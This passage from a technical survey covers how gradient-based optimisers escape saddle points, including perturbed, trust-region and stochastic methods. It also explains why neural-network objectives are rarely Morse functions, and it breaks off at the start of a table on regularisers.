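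Some functions also limit how long a chain can be. For analytic Morse functions that tend to −∞ in all directions, Dixit and colleagues bound the number of saddles that a run of their algorithm meets. The bound does not depend on the dimension, but it grows as the gradient away from the critical points gets smaller. Du and colleagues can include d saddles because the total height that a run climbs grows with d.

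### Perturbed gradient ascent

Noise near a saddle restores the offset that earlier saddles have shrunk. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, add a random vector of fixed length to the gradient at every step. They assume that every local maximum of J is nondegenerate and that every other critical point has positive curvature in some direction. This assumption is weaker than the Morse property, because a saddle may also have zero curvature in some directions.

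Their theorem uses a quantitative version of this assumption. At every point, either the gradient is at least a certain size, or some curvature exceeds a positive constant, or the point lies close to a maximum around which J is strongly concave. Under this assumption, with high probability, the method comes within a distance of order √η of a local maximum in about 1/η² steps, up to logarithmic factors. The bound is polynomial in the dimension d. Noise from sampling the training data can replace the added noise if the sampling noise has enough variance in every direction, as the next section discusses.

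In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) reduce the dependence of the iteration count on the dimension d from a polynomial of degree at least four to a power of log d. Their bound is for reaching an approximate second-order stationary point, where |∇J| ≤ ε and no curvature exceeds √(ρε), with ρ the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian.

1. Take ordinary gradient steps, with η of order 1/β, while the gradient is larger than a threshold of order ε.
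2. When the gradient falls below the threshold, and the last perturbation was more than T steps ago, save the current point and add a random vector from a ball of radius about ε/β.
3. Take T more ordinary steps, where T is of order β/√(ρε).
4. If J has risen by less than a set amount, of order √(ε³/ρ), stop and return the saved point. Otherwise go on.

The waiting time T is the escape time from the start of this section. If the point is not yet second-order stationary and its gradient is small, some curvature γ exceeds √(ρε), and 1/(ηγ) is then at most about β/√(ρε). A successful escape raises J by √(ε³/ρ) in T steps, or about ε²/β per step. This is also the least that an ordinary step gains when the gradient has size ε. If G is the difference between the supremum of J and its starting value, the method therefore stops after at most about βG/ε² steps. With the logarithmic factors and a failure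 probability δ, the bound is of order

(βG/ε²) · log⁴(dβG/(ε²δ)).

Without the logarithmic factor, this is the classical bound for reaching a point with a small gradient, which may be a saddle.

Escape takes longer in higher dimensions because less of the noise points along the escape direction. A random vector of length r in d dimensions typically has a component of about r/√d along any given direction, so escape takes about ln(√d)/ln(1 + ηγ) more steps than if all the noise lay along the escape direction. With η = 0.1 and γ = 1, this adds about 72 steps in a million dimensions.

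The full proof must also account for the curvature of the stable set. Like the local argument for saddle avoidance, it compares two starts that differ only along an escape direction, at least one of which must leave the neighbourhood of the saddle. Leaving raises J, because a run that moves a distance D in t steps with η ≤ 1/β raises J by at least D²/(2ηt). The starts that fail to escape therefore form a thin, possibly curved layer, which Jin and colleagues liken to a pancake. Its share of the ball's volume is at most about √d times the ratio of its thickness to the ball's radius. The thickness shrinks exponentially with T, so a logarithmic increase in T makes the probability of failure as small as required.

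In the chain of saddles, each perturbation resets the offset. With d = 10 and a push of length e/100 ≈ 0.027, the component along the escape direction is typically about 0.009, and escape takes about 34 steps at every saddle. Du and colleagues prove that, for any ε, the perturbed method gets within ε of a local maximum in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε, with probability 1 − e^(−d). In their simulations with d = 5 and d = 10, the time plain gradient descent spent at each saddle grew by a constant factor from one saddle to the next, while the perturbed method spent about the same time at each.

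A later, simpler version of the method, from Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues' *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019), adds Gaussian noise at every step, without a threshold or a waiting time, and has the same bound up to logarithmic factors. The theorem guarantees only that the run visits an approximate second-order stationary point at least once. If it runs for twice as long, half of the iterates are such points, but the theorem does not identify which ones. Because the noise continues after the iterates reach a maximum, they do not converge.

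The 2017 method does stop, and Jin and colleagues show that switching to noise-free steps afterwards gives geometric convergence if the maxima are nondegenerate. But the stopping test and the size of the perturbation depend on ε, β, ρ and G, which are rarely known. Both versions are also designed to find only second-order stationary points. The saddle of the cubic trap x³/3 − x⁴/4 − y²/2 is such a point, so the theorems allow the methods to stop there.

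*Escaping Saddle Points via Curvature-Calibrated Perturbations* (2025) gives explicit constants and shows that each escape takes at most on the order of (β/√(ρε)) log(d/δ) gradient evaluations, which again matches the escape-time formula. *Convergence Analysis of Noisy Distributed Gradient Descent for Non-convex Optimization* (2025) bounds the time it takes every agent in a network with a shared objective to get close to a local optimum. This bound does not grow exponentially with the dimension.

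### Noise inside a trust-region method

Dragomir, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A practical randomized trust-region method to escape saddle points in high dimension*, put the noise where it helps at saddles but does not prevent convergence at maxima. A trust-region method approximates the change in J near the current point by a quadratic model,

m(v) = v·∇J + ½ v·Hv,

where H is the Hessian. It looks for a step v that makes the model large within a ball of radius R. If J rises by a sufficient fraction of the predicted amount, the method accepts the step. It shrinks R after a poor prediction and may enlarge it after a good one.

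The usual solver for the inner problem is the truncated conjugate gradient method. Each iteration improves v and needs one Hessian-vector product, which takes roughly as much computation as a gradient. The solver normally starts at v = 0. At an exact saddle the gradient is zero, so the solver returns v = 0 and the outer method stays at the saddle.

Dragomir and colleagues start the solver at a small random vector instead, typically of length σ = 10⁻⁶. They also adjust the acceptance test to allow for the random start, and they add one gradient step on the model whenever the solver reaches a sphere of radius R/2.

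Near a nondegenerate maximum, the model is concave and has a single peak. Conjugate gradients converge to that peak from any start, so the noise has almost no effect on the step the solver returns. The solver's tolerance shrinks with the square of the gradient, and the outer iterates converge quadratically, as in Newton's method.

Near a strict saddle, the model also has a saddle. Dragomir and colleagues prove that each inner iteration multiplies the offset from the model's saddle, along a direction of positive curvature, by at least 1 + μ/(2β). The reason is that conjugate gradients make at least as much progress in that direction as gradient ascent on the model with step size 1/β. The initial offset is nonzero with probability one because the start is random.

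Escape can still take several outer iterations, since the solver may stop close to the model's saddle. Each time it does, the distance to the saddle of J is roughly squared. The noise keeps this distance above a positive lower bound, so the solver can stop there only about log log(d/(δσ)) times in a row before it reaches the sphere of radius R/2.

The proof uses the μ-Morse property both for the amplification rate and to guarantee a useful rise in J. Reaching the sphere does not guarantee that rise, because the solver could get there along a nearly flat direction. If every curvature at the saddle has absolute value at least μ, the gradient of the model changes by at least μR/4 between the centre and the sphere. The gradient must therefore be large at the centre or on the sphere, and a gradient step from whichever point has the large gradient gives a guaranteed rise. The extra step on the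 sphere covers the case where the gradient is large only there.

The theorem also assumes Lipschitz gradients and Hessians and a lower bound on the gradient norm away from the critical points. The μ-Morse property does not imply this lower bound. For example, the cubic trap with a small positive tilt a has this property, but its gradient at the former saddle is only a, so the bound on the number of outer iterations grows like 1/a².

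Under these assumptions the method comes within ε of a local maximum with probability at least 1 − δ and then converges to it. The number of outer iterations depends on the dimension only through log log d and on the accuracy only through log log(1/ε). Near a saddle, each outer iteration needs about √(β/μ) · log(d/(δσ)) Hessian-vector products, up to further logarithmic factors. Making σ smaller than necessary therefore increases this number only slightly.

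One objective with the μ-Morse property is J(x) = −¼‖xxᵀ − M‖², which measures how well the rank-one matrix xxᵀ approximates a positive definite matrix M with distinct eigenvalues λ₁ > … > λ_d. Its critical points are the origin and ±√λᵢ times the unit eigenvector of M for each λᵢ. The constant μ is the smallest of λ_d and the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues, so the guarantee is weak when two eigenvalues are nearly equal.

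### Why deterministic methods need about d queries

No deterministic method can match this dependence on the dimension. Dragomir and colleagues describe the result as folklore and prove it for methods in which each query returns the value of J, its gradient and one Hessian-vector product at a point the method selects.

Suppose that an adversary answers every query as if J were −½|x|². After K queries, the points and directions that the method has used span at most 2K dimensions. In a space of 2K + 1 dimensions there is therefore a unit vector q perpendicular to all of them. Let Vx be the part of x perpendicular to q, and consider

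J(x) = −½|Vx|² + 1 − cos(q·x).

This function agrees with every answer so far. It is 1-Morse, with a strict saddle of height 0 at the origin and maxima of height 2 at distance π along q. None of the K queried points is higher than the saddle. A deterministic method can therefore need at least (d − 1)/2 queries before it finds any point above the saddle.

A random vector has a nonzero component along q with probability one, so the adversary cannot prevent a randomised method from having a component along q. Starting gradient ascent at a random point also introduces randomness, but in a chain of saddles its effect can become negligible before it is needed.

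### Experiments and limits

Dragomir and colleagues compare their method, with σ set to 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, against the standard deterministic version on four problems:

- an artificial function of 100,000 variables, started near a saddle with a single positive curvature of 0.02
- the synchronisation of 1,000 points on a sphere
- low-rank approximation of a 1,000 × 3,000 matrix
- low-rank approximation of a symmetric 3,000 × 3,000 matrix

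In all four experiments, both the standard and randomised methods escaped the saddle. The randomised method performed about as well as the standard one but was not clearly better at escaping, even from starts close to a saddle. The noise would determine whether the method escapes only if it started exactly at a saddle. The experiments therefore show that adding noise to obtain the worst-case guarantee barely affects performance in practice, but not that typical problems need the guarantee.

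Several of these problems have a continuous family of optima and so violate the μ-Morse assumption. The methods still escaped the saddles, but on some of the matrix problems they needed a tiny shift of the Hessian to stay numerically stable near the optimum. For one problem, Dragomir and colleagues treated all points related by rotational symmetry as a single point. This restored the μ-Morse property, and all the methods worked well.

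The guarantee requires isolated critical points, and Dragomir and colleagues list an extension to Morse–Bott functions as future work. It also requires σ to be below a threshold that depends on unknown constants. The bound depends less favourably on β/μ and the largest permitted radius than the bounds of some less practical methods. The method also lacks a reliable stopping rule, because when the gradient is small, determining whether the current point is near a maximum or a saddle requires constants such as μ.

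## Noisy gradients at saddles and at maxima

The perturbed methods add noise deliberately. In most machine learning the gradient is noisy anyway, because computing it over all the training examples at every step would cost too much. Stochastic gradient ascent estimates the gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of examples, and takes the step

θ ← θ + η_n(∇J(θ) + ξ_n),

where ξ_n is the sampling error, which has mean zero given the current θ. Sampling noise can push a run off a saddle just as artificial noise does. But it may have no component along the escape direction, and it may vanish at the saddle itself.

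*On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues, 2020) points out that the iterates do not converge if the step size is fixed and the noise never dies out. Convergence theorems therefore assume shrinking step sizes, usually η_n = c/n^p with 0 < p ≤ 1. The sum of these step sizes is infinite, so the iterates can still travel any distance. For p > 1/2 the sum of their squares is finite, which keeps the total variance of the noise finite.

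### Pemantle's theorem

In *Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations*, Pemantle (1990) studied a particle whose n-th step has size of order 1/n and follows a smooth vector field on average. He proved that the particle cannot converge to an unstable critical point if the noise is "sufficiently omnidirectional".

His later survey, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the example of an urn of red and black balls from which we repeatedly draw three balls with replacement and add one ball of the majority colour. If x is the fraction of red balls, red is the majority with probability 3x² − 2x³, so the expected change in x is (3x² − 2x³ − x) divided by the new number of balls. This is stochastic gradient ascent on J(x) = −x²(1 − x)²/2, which has maxima at 0 and 1 and a nondegenerate minimum at 1/2. At x = 1/2 the gradient is zero, but the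 next ball still moves the fraction up or down. With probability one, the fraction tends to 0 or 1.

The proof in one dimension assumes that J rises on both sides of the unstable point p and that, near p, the average push of the noise to the left and its average push to the right both stay above a positive constant. After step n, the remaining noise has a total variance of about Σ 1/k² ≈ 1/n, so it can still move the iterate by about 1/√n. Whatever has happened so far, the noise therefore has a fixed positive chance of carrying the iterate to a distance c/√n from p. The gradient then pushes the iterate farther away, and the remaining noise, also of order 1/√n, has a fixed positive chance of failing to bring it back. On any run that converged to p, the chance of such a departure would have to tend to zero, so convergence to p has probability zero.

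Unlike the theorem for exact gradients, this one holds for every starting point, so even a run that starts exactly at the saddle leaves it.

According to *On strict convergence of stochastic gradients* (2016), Pemantle's original theorem covers hyperbolic points, bounded noise and steps of exactly 1/n. A critical point of a gradient field is hyperbolic when it is nondegenerate, so the theorem covers every saddle and minimum of a Morse function. Odile Brandière and Marie Duflo extended it to degenerate strict saddles in 1996. Raimond and Tarrès generalised these results to continuous-time processes in *Non-convergence to unstable equilibriums for continuous-time and discrete-time stochastic processes* (2023).

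A noisy run can still converge to a non-strict saddle. In the cubic example x³/3 − x⁴/4 − y²/2, a noise-free run from x = −1 with steps 1/(n + 2) covers about ln n units of flow time in n steps, so after a million steps it is still at x ≈ −0.06. If the gradient noise at each step has standard deviation 1, the noise in all later steps typically moves x by a total of only 0.001. The distance to the saddle shrinks like 1/ln n, while the total effect of the remaining noise shrinks faster, like 1/√n, so a run that is still to the left of the saddle after many steps will probably converge to it.

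### Surfaces of saddles, unbounded gradients and momentum

Mertikopoulos and colleagues extend the theorem to whole surfaces of strict saddles. They require the nonzero curvatures of J on the surface to stay away from zero, and they assume that the noise is bounded and "uniformly exciting". This means that, for some c > 0,

E[max(ξ·u, 0)] ≥ c

at every point θ and for every unit vector u, so the noise pushes in every direction by at least a fixed average amount. With steps proportional to 1/n^p for any p between 0 and 1, including 1, the probability of converging to the surface is then zero from every start.

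The proof reduces the problem to the one-dimensional argument by replacing the distance from p with a function V. This function is zero on the centre-stable surface of the saddles, and away from that surface it grows along the flow at a rate of at least a constant times V.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues also prove that the iterates converge to a connected set of critical points if J has a bounded, Lipschitz gradient that does not approach zero at infinity, and if every region where J exceeds a fixed value is bounded. If J is also a Morse function, each such set is a single point, and stochastic gradient ascent therefore converges to a local maximum with probability one, wherever it starts.

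Sampling noise often fails the uniform condition. The deviations of N individual gradients from their mean add up to zero, so they span at most N − 1 dimensions. If the model has N or more parameters, as a network with more weights than training examples does, some direction receives no noise and the condition fails. Mertikopoulos and colleagues write that generic objectives satisfy the condition when there are at least as many examples as parameters, but strictly one more example is needed. When the condition fails, the run can still escape if the noise has a component along the escape direction, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

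*Almost Sure Saddle Avoidance of Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Liu and Yuan, 2023) drops the assumption of a bounded gradient, which even quadratic functions violate. The noisy gradients need to be bounded only on bounded regions, which always holds for smooth objectives when the data set is finite. The step sizes shrink like 1/n^p with 1/2 < p ≤ 1. The theorem still assumes the uniform noise condition and a gradient that is Lipschitz on the whole space. The Lipschitz assumption excludes the two-peak landscape, whose curvature is unbounded.

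Their theorem is the first of this kind for momentum methods. Heavy-ball momentum adds a multiple b < 1 of the last displacement v to each step. At each step, the combination z = θ + bv/(1 − b) moves by η_n/(1 − b) times the noisy gradient at θ. This is stochastic gradient ascent on z, except that the gradient is evaluated at θ. Since v tends to zero, so does z − θ, and the argument for plain stochastic gradient ascent applies.

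### The time scale for small noise

These theorems do not bound the time to escape. Hu and Li (2017), in *On the fast convergence of random perturbations of the gradient flow*, estimate it for Morse functions, using the gradient flow with a small random perturbation,

dθ = ∇J(θ)dt + εσ(θ)dW,

where W is Brownian motion and the noise acts in all directions. Near a saddle the noise soon creates an offset of order ε along the escape direction. If the curvature there is γ, escape then takes about ln(1/ε)/γ units of time, as it would from an offset of that size without noise. Yuri Kifer had proved this for a single saddle, along with the fact that the run typically leaves in the direction of largest positive curvature.

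Hu and Li bound the expected time for a run to pass k saddles and reach a local maximum. As ε tends to zero, this time is at most about (k/γ)·ln(1/ε), where γ is now a lower bound on the largest positive curvature at each saddle. The bound grows linearly with k, whereas in the chain of saddles without noise each delay was several times as long as the one before.

For stochastic ascent with a small fixed step η, the matching noise level is ε = √η, and one unit of time takes 1/η steps. The bound becomes

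k/(2γη) · ln(1/η)

steps. With γ = 1 it is about 230 steps per saddle for η = 0.01 and about 3,450 for η = 0.001. Hu and Li derive this for the continuous process and do not bound the error in replacing discrete steps with it. They also assume that a twice-differentiable change of coordinates makes the flow linear near each saddle, and they acknowledge that problems in statistical machine learning may violate this assumption.

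### Noise that vanishes at the saddle

Noise that shrinks to zero at a saddle can keep a run there instead of pushing it away. Suppose the data consist of two equally common examples with objectives 7x²/2 and −5x²/2. Their average, J(x) = x²/2, has curvature 1 at the origin, which is a strict saddle in the broad sense that includes minima. Both examples have zero gradient at the origin, so the noise is zero there. An ascent step multiplies x by 1 + 7η or 1 − 5η with equal probability.

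With η = 0.1, the factors are 1.7 and 0.5. They average 1.1, so the mean offset grows by 10% per step, exactly as it would without noise. But a typical run has about as many steps of each kind, and one of each multiplies x by 1.7 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the typical offset shrinks by about 8% per step (√0.85 ≈ 0.92). After a hundred steps, the mean offset is nearly 14,000 times its initial size, while the median is about 0.0003 times its initial size. About one run in ten is farther from the saddle than at the start after a hundred steps, and fewer than one in 50,000 are after a thousand. The run converges to the saddle with probability one.

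The outcome depends on the step size:

| η | Factors | Mean change per step | Typical change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.07 and 0.95 | +1% | +0.8% |
| 0.05 | 1.35 and 0.75 | +5% | +0.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 and 0.5 | +10% | −8% |
| 0.2 | 2.4 and 0 | +20% | lands on the saddle |
| 0.3 | 3.1 and −0.5 | +30% | +24% |

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, give the general rule for quadratic objectives of this kind. The method converges to the saddle in probability if the mean of ln|1 + ηh| is negative, where h is the curvature of a randomly chosen example. Here that happens for η between about 0.057 and 0.269. Above this range, the run escapes only because the steps overshoot, which would also drive it away from a true maximum. Below the range, the typical offset grows by at most 1.4% per step, at η = 1/35. Ziyin and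 colleagues prove that, for suitably chosen data, escape can be arbitrarily slow even with the best step size up to 1.

The same paper explains that this does not contradict the earlier theorems, because its example uses a fixed step size and noise that shrinks near the saddle but is unbounded far from it, so the noise can bring distant iterates back. Shrinking the steps usually solves the problem, because the gradient's contribution to ln|x| is proportional to η, while the harmful effect of the noise is proportional to η². With steps 1/(n + 5) in the example above, x grows roughly in proportion to n in the long run. With steps 1/n, however, the fifth step has η = 0.2, so half of all runs land exactly on the saddle and never leave. Pemantle's survey notes more generally that, without conditions on the noise, one can easily construct a process that converges to a repelling point with positive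 probability.

Ziyin and colleagues also tested a network with two weights, output w₂(w₁x)², a single input x = 1 and a label that is −1 or 2 with equal probability. With a step size of 0.001, the runs reached the global optimum, where the loss is 2.25. With a step size of 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at the origin, where the loss is 2.5. The Hessian at the origin is zero, so this is not a clean test of strict saddles. Neighbouring points with w₁ = 0 and w₂ < 0 are local maxima of J, so a run could get stuck there even without noise. Ziyin and colleagues describe their constructions as toy examples and leave their relevance to deep learning open.

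### Symmetry and stochastic collapse

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, trace the many places in networks where the noise vanishes in some directions to symmetries. Suppose two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights. Swapping them leaves the network's output unchanged, so every example gives both neurons the same gradient, and they remain identical for the rest of training. The weights for which the two neurons agree therefore form an invariant set, which stochastic gradient methods never leave once they enter it. A neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero gives another such set if its activation function is zero at zero. Near an invariant set of this kind, the noise perpendicular to the set is proportional to the distance from it, as in the example with two quadratics.

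In one dimension, Chen and colleagues derive a condition for the set {0} to attract nearby runs. Let D(x) be η/(2b) times the variance of a single example's gradient, where b is the minibatch size. In the continuous approximation, the set attracts if

J″(0) < D″(0)/2,

and it does not if the inequality is reversed. Thus even a point from which J rises on both sides can attract, provided the curvature is small enough relative to the noise. For the two quadratic examples the condition gives η > 1/18 ≈ 0.056, close to the exact threshold of 0.057.

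Their main illustration has the same objective as the x-coordinate of the two-peak landscape, with noise of size ζ|x|. For ζ < 1, the long-run distribution of a run that starts at positive x has its highest density at x = √(1 − ζ²), so the noise shifts the point of highest density from the peak towards the saddle. Between ζ = 1 and ζ = √2, the density is highest at the saddle, but runs keep leaving it. For ζ ≥ √2, the distribution collapses onto the saddle.

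Chen and colleagues then trained the image classifiers VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They found large groups of neurons with nearly identical weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons, while the effect of batch size was less regular. Attraction by noise predicts this pattern. But an invariant set can also attract because J decreases away from it, so the neuron counts alone do not show that training ended at saddles.

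Collapse also does not always harm the result. In their experiments, keeping the learning rate high for longer left fewer independent neurons and gave higher test accuracy after they lowered the rate. Their explanation is that lowering the rate can make an attracting set repelling, but a run already very close to the set takes a long time to leave. The high-dimensional version of their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they prove it only for the continuous approximation.

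### Settling at a nondegenerate maximum

Noise that persists at a maximum keeps the iterates moving around it. Near a maximum with curvature −m, a step of size η multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηm and adds noise ηξ. If ξ has standard deviation s, the variance of the displacement approaches ηs²/(m(2 − ηm)), or about ηs²/(2m) for small steps. With η = 0.1 and m = s = 1, the root-mean-square distance from the maximum is about 0.23. Reducing this distance tenfold requires steps about a hundred times as small.

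Decreasing the step size removes the fluctuations. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that, near a nondegenerate maximum, steps proportional to 1/n^p make the mean squared distance to the maximum decrease like 1/n^p, provided the run stays nearby. With exact gradients and a fixed step size, convergence is geometric, so sampling noise makes it much slower.

The best rate, 1/n, requires a large enough constant in the step size. With step size c/n, the initial displacement shrinks only like n^(−cm), so for c = 0.1 and m = 1, a million iterations reduce it about fourfold. With step size 0.1/√n, the initial displacement is negligible after a million iterations, and the remaining fluctuations have a standard deviation of only about 0.007s. As a compromise, Mertikopoulos and colleagues suggest a long phase with a fixed step size followed by a cooldown with a shrinking one. When they trained a ResNet-18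 network on CIFAR-10, the cooldown lowered the training loss no matter when they started it.

The noise may also carry a run out of the basin. In the cubic example tilted by −0.01, a strict saddle at x ≈ 0.106 separates the poor maximum at x ≈ −0.096 from the good one at x ≈ 0.990. With η = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the formula for small steps gives fluctuations of about 0.24 around the poor maximum. This is more than the distance to the saddle, so a run soon leaves. Around the good maximum the fluctuations are about 0.11, an eighth of the distance to the saddle. For noise of constant size, Hendrik Kramers's classical estimate gives about 57,000 steps before a run leaves the good maximum, and about 40 million if the step size is halved. The time grows exponentially with the barrier height divided by ηs².

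Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that, for any δ > 0, a run with shrinking steps that starts close enough to a nondegenerate maximum stays near it forever with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the step sizes start small enough.

### Surfaces of maxima and repeated runs

Fehrman, Gess and Jentzen (2019), in *Convergence rates for the stochastic gradient descent method for non-convex objective functions*, treat maxima that are not isolated. They assume that, in some open region, the global maxima of J form a smooth surface on which the rank of the Hessian equals the number of dimensions perpendicular to the surface. This is the Morse–Bott condition, imposed only on one piece of the set of global maxima. The maximum of −x⁴ does not satisfy it, because the Hessian there has rank 0 instead of 1. Their theorem makes no assumption about saddles or other maxima.

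The method draws K random starts from a bounded region that contains part of the surface. It runs stochastic gradient ascent from each with steps r/n^ρ, where r is small and 2/3 < ρ < 1, and keeps the best result. If the results can be compared exactly, the probability that the best one is still at least ε below the maximum of J after n steps is at most

[κ + C(1/(ε²n^ρ) + n^(1−ρ)/√b)]^K,

where b is the minibatch size and C a constant. The number κ < 1 covers starts outside the basin and part of the chance that a run from inside it fails. The term 1/(ε²n^ρ) accounts for runs that have not yet come close enough. The last term reflects the risk that noise carries a run away, and it grows with n. It is of the order of the sum of the step sizes multiplied by the typical size of the minibatch noise, as if all the noise pushed the same way. Longer runs therefore need larger minibatches under this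 bound, although the result of Mertikopoulos and colleagues shows that near an isolated maximum shrinking the steps is enough.

Repeating the run makes up for the missing assumptions about saddles. Even if half of all starts lead to a non-strict saddle, as in the cubic example, the probability that ten independent runs all fail is about one in a thousand, as long as the other terms are small. But the constants κ and C depend on the objective, and κ can be close to 1 when the basin fills only a small part of the starting region.

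With ρ = 3/4, improving the accuracy ε tenfold takes about 460 times as many steps and minibatches about 22 times as large, so the total computation rises by a factor of 10,000. Choosing points at random and keeping the best takes more computation than this whenever the surface has more than four perpendicular dimensions. Fehrman and colleagues expect that to be true in all practical machine learning. They apply the theorem to a linear network with four parameters and a ReLU network with two.

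## Why neural-network losses are rarely Morse functions

Almost every linear tilt turns an objective into a Morse function, but the objectives of neural networks are usually exceptions. Their critical points tend to come in continuous families, and every point of such a family is degenerate. To see why, let f(θ, x) be the output, a single number, of a network with weights θ on input x, and let

J(θ) = −½ Σᵢ (f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

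be the negative squared error on n training examples.

### Continuous symmetries

A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs the larger of z and 0. Multiplying its incoming weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change. The network computes the same function for every c, so each hidden neuron adds one direction in which J stays constant.

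When a continuous symmetry moves a critical point, it produces a family of critical points, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in the direction of motion. A symmetry that leaves the point in place forces no zero eigenvalue. For example, the objective −(ab − 1)²/2 is unchanged by the rescaling (a, b) → (ca, b/c). This rescaling moves the maxima along the hyperbola ab = 1, so they are all degenerate, but it does not move the origin, which is a nondegenerate saddle.

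Linear networks have many more symmetries, because any invertible matrix can be inserted between two layers along with its inverse. For a linear network with N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs, *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) constructs N² independent flat directions at a maximum and finds that generically only NC curvatures are nonzero. For N = 20 and C = 3, 400 of the 460 directions are flat. With ReLU activation, only the 20 rescalings remain exact symmetries.

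### More parameters than constraints

To fit the training data exactly, the d weights must satisfy the n equations f(θ, xᵢ) = yᵢ. The implicit function theorem shows that the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension d − n wherever the n gradients ∇f(θ, xᵢ) are linearly independent. If the activation function is smooth, Sard's theorem guarantees this independence at every solution for almost every choice of labels.

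Every exact fit is a global maximum of J, so if d > n and the network can fit the data, J has a surface of maxima and is not a Morse function. For example, a network with a million weights that fits 50,000 examples has a 950,000-dimensional set of maxima. Bottman and colleagues credit Y. Cooper with proving in 2021 that the global optima form such a set in several standard settings.

On this surface the Hessian is −Σᵢ ∇f(θ, xᵢ)∇f(θ, xᵢ)ᵀ, which has rank n. Its only flat directions are tangent to the surface, so J has the Morse–Bott property there and gradient ascent still converges at a geometric rate. But J is usually not concave, even near a maximum. For example, a straight segment between two nearby points of the hyperbola ab = 1 leaves the hyperbola, and J is lower inside the segment than at its ends. Belkin and co-authors therefore replace local convexity of the loss with a variant of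 the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which they argue holds on most, but not all, of the parameter space of an over-parameterised network.

### Redundant neurons

With more examples than parameters, the dimension count no longer applies, but redundant neurons can still make J degenerate. Suppose a network is at a critical point and has a hidden neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights u ≠ 0. Replacing this neuron with two neurons that both have incoming weights w, and have outgoing weights tu and (1 − t)u, leaves the output unchanged. The derivatives of J with respect to each new neuron's outgoing weights equal those for the original neuron, and the derivatives with respect to the incoming weights are t and 1 − t times the original ones, so all of them are zero. The wider network therefore has a line of critical points, one for each t, whatever the data.

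For some networks, redundant parameters are the only thing that keeps the objective from being a Morse function. Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, studies networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation function, trained with squared error on a randomly drawn regression problem. He calls a parameter vector efficient if no smaller network computes the same function. On the set of efficient parameters, the objective is almost surely a Morse function, so each local maximum there is isolated and J is strongly concave around it. The theorem comes from Benning and Dereich (2025), *In almost all shallow analytic neural network optimization landscapes*. The result cannot extend to a small training set that the network fits with more parameters than it needs, because the maxima then form a surface by the dimension count.

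### Permutations only make copies

Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the output unchanged. But this symmetry is discrete rather than continuous, so it does not force the Hessian to have a zero eigenvalue. It maps each critical point to one with the same curvatures.

*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) proves that the global maxima are nondegenerate when a network whose output is the sum of k ReLU neurons learns to reproduce another network of the same form and size. The outgoing weights are not trained, so there is no rescaling symmetry. The k! orderings of the neurons give k! isolated global maxima, and at each one every curvature is at most −(1/4 − 1/(2π)) ≈ −0.09. The proof works only when the two networks have the same number of neurons.

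### Weight decay on two weights

Weight decay can break a rescaling symmetry, because rescaling changes the sum of the squared weights. Subtracting the penalty from the two-weight objective gives

J(a, b) = −(ab − 1)²/2 − ε(a² + b²)/2, with 0 < ε < 1.

At a critical point, (1 − ab)b = εa and (1 − ab)a = εb. The only solutions are the origin and the two points a = b = ±√(1 − ε). At each of these two points, the Hessian has −1 on the diagonal and −1 + 2ε off it, so the curvature is −(2 − 2ε) along (1, 1) and −2ε along (1, −1). The origin is still a nondegenerate strict saddle. J is now a Morse function, and the discrete symmetry (a, b) → (−a, −b) swaps its two maxima.

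With small weight decay ε, the condition number κ = (1 − ε)/ε is large. For ε = 10⁻⁴, gradient ascent needs about 69,000 steps to reduce a small error a millionfold, even with the best fixed step size. Under gradient flow, a² − b² shrinks by the factor e^(−2εt), whereas it stays constant without decay. From (2, 0) with ε = 0.01, the flow soon comes close to the hyperbola, near (2.06, 0.49), and then drifts slowly along it towards (0.995, 0.995). After 100 units of time, a² − b² has fallen only from 4 to 0.54. The slow phase hardly affects J, since a small displacement δ from the maximum in the flat direction lowers J by only about εδ². It matters mainly if the aim is to find the particular maximum that weight decay selects.

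*On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) computes the curvatures for a product of D weights, for any D. In the notation used here, with a penalty of ε/2 times each squared weight, D − 1 of the curvatures at a nonzero global maximum are −2ε. The remaining one is −(Dw^(2D−2) + 2ε − Dε), where w is the common absolute value of the weights. For all but two target values, the curvatures are the same at every global maximum. Without the penalty, they vary along the set of maxima.

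### Vectors instead of numbers

If a and b are vectors with at least two components and J = −(a·b − 1)²/2 − ε(|a|² + |b|²)/2, equal weight decay no longer isolates the maxima. The same equations give a = b with |a|² = 1 − ε, so the maxima form a sphere (a circle for two components). Rotating a and b together changes neither a·b nor the penalty. The curvature is zero along this sphere and at most the larger of −2ε and −(2 − 2ε) across it, so J is a Morse–Bott function but not a Morse function.

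Unequal decay breaks the rotational symmetry. With two components, let the decay coefficient be ε₁ for the first component of both vectors and a larger ε₂ for the second. Two maxima on the first axis and two strict saddles on the second then replace the circle. When the two coefficients are close, the smallest curvature at the maxima has magnitude ε₂ − ε₁. With ε₁ = 0.010 and ε₂ = 0.011, this curvature is −0.001 and κ is nearly 2,000, compared with 99 for a single pair of weights with ε = 0.01.

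### Which regularisers give a Morse function

Bottman and colleagues examine three regularisers for networks with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU:

| Penalty subtracted from J | Linear networks | Smooth nonlinear networks |
|---|---|---|
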